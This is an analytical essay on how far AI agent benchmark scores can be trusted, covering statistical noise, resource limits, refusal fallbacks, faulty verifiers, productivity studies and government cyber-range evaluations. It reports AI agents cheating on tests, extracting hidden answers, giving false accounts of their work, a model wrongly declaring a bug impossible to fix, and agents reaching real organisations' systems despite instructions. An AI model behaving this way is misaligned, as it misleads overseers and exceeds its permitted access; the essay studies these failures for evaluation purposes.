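$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{attempts}}}{k}\right)},$$

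where the first *V* measures how much the success rate differs from task to task, and the second measures how much the result varies between attempts at one task. More attempts reduce only the second. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, five attempts reveal no more than one, and the margin stays at 12 points. If the two parts are equal, five attempts bring it down to about 9.

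The Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives margins of error of 3.1 points for Opus 5.5 and 2.8 for Astra. These cover only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. If they are 95% margins, as their size suggests, the margin on the 6.6-point gap between the two models is about 4 points. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code therefore probably beats Astra in Codex on these tasks, but it's less certain that it would win on 66 new ones.

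Chance affects scores on larger benchmarks too. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models and two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. A gain of two or three points reported from a single run may therefore be due entirely to chance.

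### The computer

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model.

The cause was a memory limit. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory, which Anthropic's system had enforced as a strict limit. If a container briefly exceeded it, the system killed the container and the attempt failed. The official leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

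Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.01).

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut container errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch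 and need very little memory.

A tight resource limit favours economical agents, and a generous one favours agents that use whatever they are given. Both can be fair tests, but they measure different abilities. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models but hasn't tested rival models rigorously. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.5 points.

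Staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the models respond more slowly when many customers use them, though they didn't measure this. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard gap below three points unless both setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench used the study's method to set the resources for version 4.0, so resource settings should cause less error there than they did on 2.0.

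### Harnesses and refusals

Changing the harness can change which model comes first. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. With both models in Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points. Both gaps are within the margins of error, so the ranking is undecided. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 was 88%, but R&D World reports that Anthropic got about 83% for the same model in a plainer harness.

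Different time limits also make scores hard to compare. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) lists two Terminal-Bench scores for Mythos Preview, 82% on version 2.0 and 92.1% on version 2.1. The version, the harness and the time limit all differ, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

Safety filters can also make it unclear which model earned a score. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but R&D World notes that Fable 5 refused in 20.9% of attempts, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. If Anthropic had counted those attempts as failures, the score would have been at most 79.1%. The reported score fairly describes what customers get, since they get the same substitution, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone. On AutomationBench, a test of business software tasks, Zapier ran Opus 5.5 without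 a substitute and counted every intervention by the filters as a failure. Anthropic points out that this made the score lower than it would be in practice. Refusals also affected results on ExploitGym and SRE-Bench.

### Cheating

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

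A small example shows why the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tester drops those three attempts. METR's estimates for Sol vary far more, because they depend on a few very long tasks:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
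|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding attempts where the agent cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. It may also inflate the estimate if cheating is more common on tasks that the agent can't do honestly.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is the right choice for measuring how often an agent does the job by the rules, but it can underrate the agent's ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its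 conclusions.

A model can raise its score by looking up a published fix instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, had an AI agent read the records of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The reviewing agent judged that Opus had looked up the fix in 63% of them. When Cursor removed the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73%.

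If the 63% is right, Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix for about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so, so it could apparently have worked out about three-quarters of those fixes itself. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54%. These drops are stronger evidence than the 63%, because that figure depends on an AI agent's reading of the records. However, the restrictions may also have removed some legitimate help.

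### Faulty verifiers

OpenAI has audited both of these SWE-bench collections and advised against relying on either. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem that the project's developers later fixed. The agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

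OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests would run only if the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name the agent had no way of knowing. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

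The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, leaving little room to measure progress beyond the best published score of 80.9%.

A faulty test can reward contamination, because an agent that remembers the original fix can pass even when good reasoning alone would not be enough. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled the setting from the project's release notes. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of published fixes.

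OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

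Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that are too lenient and accept an incomplete fix. On others, the models may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered the fix or looked it up. The faults can therefore raise or lower a score, so adding 30 points would not correct it.

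OpenAI chose the tasks, recruited the reviewers and counted the results for both audits. The published examples are convincing and anyone can check them, but the totals don't rest on an independent review. The engineers also saw only tasks that models had failed or the filter had flagged. Without a comparison group of ordinary tasks, we can't tell how many faults they would have found in any set of tasks, or how many the selection missed. Lenient tests are especially easy to miss in an audit of failures, because agents pass them. OpenAI also had a commercial interest. When Buntz compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in April, Anthropic's led on SWE-bench Pro. This interest doesn't justify rejecting the findings, but it makes it more important for someone else to repeat the work. Terminal-Bench's makers found faults in a similar share of their own tasks, which makes OpenAI's totals more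 plausible.

### A small test that went wrong

A test with only a handful of programs can go wrong in ways that a percentage doesn't show. Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protection, spent a couple of weeks testing whether obfuscation still prevents AI agents from recovering secrets. It gave Claude Code stripped programs with text hidden in them. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had 80 minutes to recover the text and write a script to extract it.

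In one session, Quarkslab had left the answer key in the agent's working folder. The agent read the correct text there and returned it with a fluent but false account of how it had decrypted it. Some other correct answers came from an earlier session, because Quarkslab had hidden the same text in two similar programs.

In several sessions, the agent submitted a script that was presented as running part of the program in an emulator, but the script contained no emulator and just printed the answer. The record of one such session shows that the agent had found the correct answer through real work, though not in the way the script presented. It had copied the program's decoding formula and noticed that the formula gave the same result for any input, so no emulator was needed.

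A verifier that compared only the final text would have passed all of these attempts. A better one would run the submitted script on a new program with the same protection but different hidden text, much as CrackMeBench tests key generators on usernames the agent hasn't seen. Printing the original text would then fail, and an old answer key wouldn't help.

Quarkslab concludes that AI hasn't broken obfuscation, because the agents always worked around the protection instead of undoing it. But they often got the text, at one stage in about 45 minutes on average, and a customer paying to keep the text secret will hardly care how they got it. Quarkslab calls the work exploratory and gives no success rates, so it is better evidence about how to design such a test than about how well obfuscation works.

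### What a report must state

Anthropic's 82% for Mythos Preview is a good example of a score that readers can interpret. According to a third-party summary of the model's system card, the model ran in Terminus 2 at maximum effort, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. It had a million tokens per task and the standard time limits. Each container was guaranteed the recommended resources, and the system stopped it only at three times that amount. At a minimum, a report should state:

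- **Model settings:** the exact model, its effort level and the longest reply it may give. Sonnet 5 sometimes hit its reply limit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the team had not switched on a higher one.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the tools it offers and whether the agent can use the internet.
- **Budget:** the limits on time, tokens and money, plus the memory and processing power that each container is guaranteed and the point at which the system stops it.
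- **Attempts:** how many the agent made at each task, how the testers combined them, and whether the margin of error covers new tasks or only new runs.
- **Safeguards:** whether safety filters were on, whether another model took over after a refusal, and how the testers counted refusals and cheating.
- **Task version:** the release of the benchmark and any tasks left out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems.

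## Do high scores mean more useful work?

Agents that score well on these tests help people write a lot more code, but the increase in software that reaches users is much smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by only 30%.

Benchmarks test only part of what makes a software change useful. Suppose a cinema wants a student price and an agent changes the ticket program in two minutes. Before that, somebody had to decide who counts as a student and what students pay (specification). Afterwards, a colleague has to check the change (review), and it has to work on the ticket machines alongside the other software (integration). Next year, someone has to change it again when prices go up (maintenance). The cinema also earns nothing extra unless students come (demand). A benchmark task comes with a written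 specification, uses a verifier instead of a reviewer, and leaves out integration, maintenance and demand.

### An experiment with 48 analysts

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct experiment on low-level work. In it, 48 people were asked to reverse-engineer two small programs, one with help from a language model and one without. Half of the participants called themselves experts and had six years' experience on average, while the novices had two. Doria and colleagues later compared agents with these participants on the same programs.

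Everyone worked in IDA Pro and could read the programs but not run them. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, IDA also had commands that asked a model to summarise a function, rename its variables or look for security flaws, and a chat window for anything else. The participants then explained in writing how one could get at a secret file. Two researchers marked each explanation out of 8, and the main measure was

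$$\text{understanding rate} = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{minutes spent}}.$$

Someone who earns 4 points in 40 minutes has the same rate as someone who earns 8 in 80, so a higher rate can mean that people worked faster without understanding more.

Novices averaged about 0.07 points a minute with the model and 0.04 without it, a gain of about 98% when calculated from unrounded rates. This brought them level with the experts, whose rate hardly changed with the model.

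The 98% gain is less certain than it looks, because elsewhere the paper gives the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, not 0.04, which would put the gain nearer 17%. It is also uncertain whether the novices matched the experts. The study didn't find a difference between the groups, but with only 24 people in each, it could easily have missed one. It is fairly believable that the novices gained something, but the size of the gain isn't settled.

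With the model, experts worked through four functions that implement standard methods more than twice as fast. One was Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. But they spent over three times as long on two functions with logic specific to the program. A model that recognises Base64 saves an expert some routine work, but the expert still has to understand the unusual parts.

### How the model did harm

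Three participants reported a security flaw that didn't exist, each after the model had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. People who used the flaw-finding command more often also scored lower, though those who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it.

Overall, people didn't make mistakes more often when they used the model. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, and ten of those 20 were written with the model. The model may have affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

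With the model's help, experts also ended up with 84 labels (names, types and comments) instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41. Only the labels that people added themselves were associated with higher scores. Basque and colleagues suggest that an analyst who names a function has to commit to an idea of what it does. The cause could also run the other way, since people who understand more have more to name. Still, one of the habits most closely linked to a high rate was reading the model's summary and then renaming the function by hand.

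The ten fastest and ten slowest learners sent the model similar numbers of requests in total, but the fastest sent half as many per function (1.7 against 3.4). Most of the fastest learners asked when they first opened a function and then moved on. This doesn't show that others would learn faster by doing the same.

Five of the ten fastest people were experts, compared with one of the ten slowest. Someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to ask about it again.

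Experts also rated several of the commands as more useful than their results showed. Surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them could overstate the benefit in the same way.

The study ran in 2024 and 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default model. The best agents of 2026 can analyse the same two programs without human help in about 11 minutes, so the study is out of date as a measure of what models can do. It is still good evidence of what happens when people get fluent advice that they can't easily check.

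### More code than releases

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests from 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that somebody normally reviews before merging it into the main code. If reviewers have no more hours than before, each pull request now gets about 48% of the review time it used to get.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further, to finished releases. Their two figures fit together if coding is only part of the effort behind a release. Suppose it takes a share *s* of that effort, AI makes it *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then the whole job speeds up by

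$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

A 180% rise in activity corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. With that value, releases rise by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the effort. Even if agents wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the effort would remain.

The 36% is only the value that makes the formula fit, and the gap between activity and releases could have other explanations. Developers with an agent may save their work in smaller pieces, which looks like more activity, or start projects they never finish. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller.

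Demand is harder to measure. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads didn't rise along with releases. Download counts don't reflect one hospital's daily use of a tool, but for software meant for the public, the gap suggests that some of the additional releases had few users.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

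Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed the maintainers human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, and the estimate of one half already allows for this. The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, and some of the rejected patches probably needed only small changes. The result is therefore better evidence of how far a test score overstates finished work than of what an agent could achieve with a reviewer's help.

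FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Kernel patches raise a similar problem, since a plausible patch may not be equivalent to the reference fix.

On a kernel mailing list, one reviewer went through *mm: reliable 1GB page allocation*, a series of 40 patches partly written with Claude Opus 4.7. The reviewer found one human developer's patches reasonable but complained that the AI-assisted ones were full of extremely dense comments, too specific to follow. Such comments wouldn't make any test fail, but they add maintenance work because somebody has to correct them whenever the code changes.

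A polished explanation can also make a reviewer more suspicious. In December 2025, the kernel developer Matthew Wilcox dismissed the description of an AI-assisted patch as convincingly worded but hallucinated. Levin (2025), who had submitted the patch, replied that he had spent hours on the problem and posted the full test log. Whoever was right, two experienced people were now spending time on whether to believe the description.

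*Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets*, from the Linux news site LWN, describes two large contributions that were received rather differently, even though both came from established and respected developers.

### Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows how fast the work can go when most of the steps are already settled. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it mainly in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he used AI to port it to Rust in 11 days.

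A port hardly needs a new specification, because the old program already shows how the new one should behave. Carlini's agents had the same kind of help from GCC when they wrote their compiler. Rust's compiler provides another check by rejecting many of the memory mistakes that cause bugs like the one in the ticket printer's driver, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe.

The port also had users waiting for it, and its supervisor knew the program better than anyone. An engineer new to Bun would have found it much harder to judge which differences mattered. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025, so this isn't a neutral trial. Producing the port took 11 days, but how hard it will be to maintain depends on how well Bun's developers understand the new code, which they will learn over years.

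### Torvalds's kernel patches

In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, published kernel patches written largely by Claude Code. They address a slowdown when several processor cores read small pieces of the same file. The data is already in memory, but every read has to update a shared counter that the kernel uses to track whether the memory is in use.

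Before the patches, every reader of the shared data had to update the same record before and after reading. Waiting to make those updates took much longer than the reading itself. The patches remove the updates. Instead, the kernel waits until every reader that might still be using the memory has finished before reusing it.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* gives the results from Torvalds's laptop, in reads per second:

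| Threads reading the file | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 million | nearly 9 million |
| 4 | 9–12 million | 25–26 million |
| 8 | about 10 million | 30–33 million |

The benefit depends on how many threads compete for the counter. With one there is no queue, and the patches make little difference.

Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a much larger, 23-fold gain in a synthetic benchmark, but doesn't say which computer ran it. Torvalds expected machines with more processors to benefit more, so a large server might explain the difference. He also warned that "no real load" would show such a gain.

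The formula for releases explains why. If a program spends 1% of its time on these reads, making them 23 times as fast saves less than 1% of its total running time. A busy database might spend 10% of its time on them, but would still save less than 10%. Even a 1% saving would be worth having, though, for software that runs on so many servers.

### What the expert did

Torvalds supplied most of the information a benchmark would have put in the task description. He knew the problem and had drafted his own solution in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Under his direction, Claude Code then wrote the code, the test programs, a review and the first draft of the explanation. He ran the measurements himself.

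The remaining steps took longer. TecnoAndroid's *Linus Torvalds scrive patch per il kernel Linux con Claude Code* reports that Torvalds considered the delay in reusing memory the least settled part of the work. Some reads also became slower because the new method fails on them and the kernel has to start again with the old one. As of 13 October, the patches had not been merged into the main kernel.

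About a week after Torvalds published the code, Kiryl Shutsemau, an engineer at Meta, reworked it and tested it with 64 threads on several file systems. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds' AI Code Improved* describes the results as very promising, but Shutsemau was still asking other developers for comments, and parts of the design were still undecided. The AI had helped restart work on a problem that several developers had failed to solve, but Linux users didn't yet have a faster kernel as a result.

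In a second case that month, Torvalds used a model mainly to understand code. A developer had reported a bug in one of the kernel's data structures and supplied a fix, but Torvalds found the code too hard to follow. According to Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable*, he used a model to help split the long functions into readable ones, then ran the code through a test program. The tests confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013.

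Here AI made the review easier instead of adding to the queue. Three faults survived in the kernel for 13 years, which shows how slowly maintenance problems can come to light. A few months without trouble after an AI-written change are therefore weak evidence that the change is sound.

Torvalds also had to overrule the model at times. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), he describes tracking down a graphics-driver bug in August, when the model told him several times that the problem was impossible to solve and that they should just write a report. He persisted, and the model kept adding debugging code and analysing the output until they had a fix. A less experienced programmer might well have accepted the model's conclusion and given up.

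### What optimists and sceptics expect

Torvalds is optimistic. In July, in another message that Willison quotes, he wrote that whether AI is useful is "no longer in question today". He also says that an automated reviewer used by the kernel team outperforms people and catches basic mistakes that nobody should have submitted. If he is right, the steps around coding will speed up too. As time horizons grow, agents could also take on some of the testing and integration that people do now.

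If the optimists are right, releases should start catching up with coding activity. Experts should clearly benefit if someone repeats the experiment by Basque and colleagues with current agents, and supervisors like Sumner and Torvalds should step in less often.

Sceptics can accept that the tools are useful and still doubt that they will greatly increase the total amount of useful work. They think the slow steps depend on people who know what the software is for and will be responsible for it later. If so, producing code faster mostly adds to those people's backlog, as AI-generated reports already have on the kernel's security list. Sceptics would therefore expect activity to keep growing much faster than releases, maintainers to reject or ignore more of what they receive, and the biggest successes to be jobs like the Bun port, where new code can be checked against a working program.

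So far the sceptics have better evidence on the size of the gain. Experts in the 2024–25 experiment hardly benefited, releases rose far less than coding did, and maintainers refused many patches that had passed their tests. But most of that evidence comes from older models, and it doesn't show that the slow steps can't be sped up. Torvalds's second case is a small example of a model speeding up review, where sceptics expect work to pile up.

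## How much do these skills help attackers and defenders?

AI agents can break into a simulated company network without human help, and they can find real bugs for Linux kernel maintainers. Neither result shows how much an attacker or a defender gains by using an agent. Researchers call this gain uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what they would achieve without it.

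### Why a high score isn't uplift

Suppose researchers copy the cinema's computer network and ask people to break in and reach the ticket records. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Experts | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

If the agent succeeds half the time on its own, a benchmark would score it at 50%, but nobody could work out from that score how much the agent helps the novices or the experts. The novices do worse with the agent than it does alone, perhaps because they stop it too early. The experts gain little because they were already better than the agent.

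An agent that fails on its own can still be useful to a person. The agent Bajaj and colleagues used for their kernel attack needed a human expert to get past one defence, so a benchmark would have counted the attempt as a failure.

To measure uplift properly, researchers would assign people at random to work with or without the AI system, give everyone the same tasks and time, and compare the averages:

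$$\text{uplift} = \bar{y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{without AI}}.$$

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't. The group without AI should still have a search engine and the usual hacking tools, since a real attacker has them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has a useful design for such a study. It compares novices who have AI models, novices who don't, experts, and the models alone. Comparing the assisted novices with the models alone shows whether the novices contribute anything, and comparing them with experts shows how close they come to expert performance.

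Two cybersecurity studies cover parts of this design. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice's progress in hacking contests with AI help and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national challenge. It reports signs of faster progress, but the comparison can't separate the effect of AI help from that of practice. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) uses competition data to study how results change with the amount of work people leave to the agent. If teams decide that amount themselves, stronger teams may choose differently, and their skill could explain some of the difference in results.

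On the defenders' side, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned controlled study in which developers repair security flaws with either an AI assistant or standard documentation. The researchers expect developers with the assistant to work faster but produce less secure repairs, and still find it helpful. Basque and colleagues have completed a similar study, in which AI helped novice analysts much more than experts, but they used an old model and tested only how well people understood programs.

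Even a good trial of this kind, which compares individuals working on one network each, would miss that an agent working alone lets one person attack many networks at the same time. Tests of autonomous success are more informative about that threat.

### The UK institute's time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs some of the most detailed tests of autonomous attacks. Like METR, it estimates time horizons, but at 80% success and for cyber tasks, including reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of this kind that take an expert 16 minutes.

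In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the suite has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all of them every time. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped the models at 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI has since reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the exact values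 even less certain.

### A network attack in 32 steps

Real attacks require an agent to combine many skills over a long period. To test whether agents can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

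In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap as large as three successes against six would still appear about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never completed it.

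The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company network. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted the weaknesses it needs. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

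### Zero Energy

AISI partly answered that with its next major result, on a harder range called Zero Energy that took five months to build. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with three separately managed parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. The agent has to recover a protected form of an administrator's password in the research part.

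In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models solved the Zero Energy cyberattack test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
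|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the typical attack took about three times as long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives only the fastest time, so its readers might think attacks are usually that quick.

The designers had planted no route to the password, so an agent couldn't succeed by finding weaknesses someone meant it to find. This makes the result much stronger evidence than The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. But all 23 successes were on the same network, so they show that the models can reliably break into that network but don't show how many others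 they could break into.

A mistake in the setup also helped the models, because a router let them reach internal systems that they should have reached only after breaking into other machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models effectively started from "assumed compromise", though without login credentials. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.

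AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, a better harness or human guidance could improve them. This fairly describes the models' abilities, but their success rate against real companies could still be below 100%, because defenders might notice a 15-hour attack.

Results from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, suggest that detection could matter a good deal. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

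The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew a similar conclusion from Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, its deputy technical chief, said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

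### How test results become access rules

AI companies use results like these to decide who gets a model and with what restrictions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model counts as High in cyber if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

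Both definitions depend largely on what a model can do by itself, so OpenAI can apply them without waiting for a trial with people. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk as a precaution, without finding that the model had definitely reached that level. This was the first time it had treated a model as High for cyber risk at launch. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, and GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since reached Critical too.

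OpenAI had delayed Astra's release in August because of its hacking abilities. The public Astra models have filters for cyber requests. People who want GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber functions must go through a separate check, OpenAI says in UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. AISI ran its tests with these safeguards off, so an ordinary customer shouldn't be able to repeat them. Filters can make a large difference, since GPT-5.5 solved nothing on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default ones on.

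But filters also hinder defenders, who may need to trigger a flaw to check that they have fixed it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been running into refusals. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses less, and expanded Daybreak, its access programme for security work. The company has to decide who counts as a defender, and a large security firm is easier to verify than someone who maintains a small open-source program in their spare time.

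Restrictions on customers don't cover every risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several incidents from that year in which agents reached the systems of real organisations while being tested.

### Four to seven months behind

A developer can enforce access rules only while it controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. The developer can't monitor or ban those users, who can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

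AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

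DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the estimate less well. It matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and wasn't among the best cyber models even at release. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and considers the range results weaker evidence. Still, an attacker needs an agent that can sustain a long operation, so the five-month gap may overstate what V4-Pro can do.

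The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

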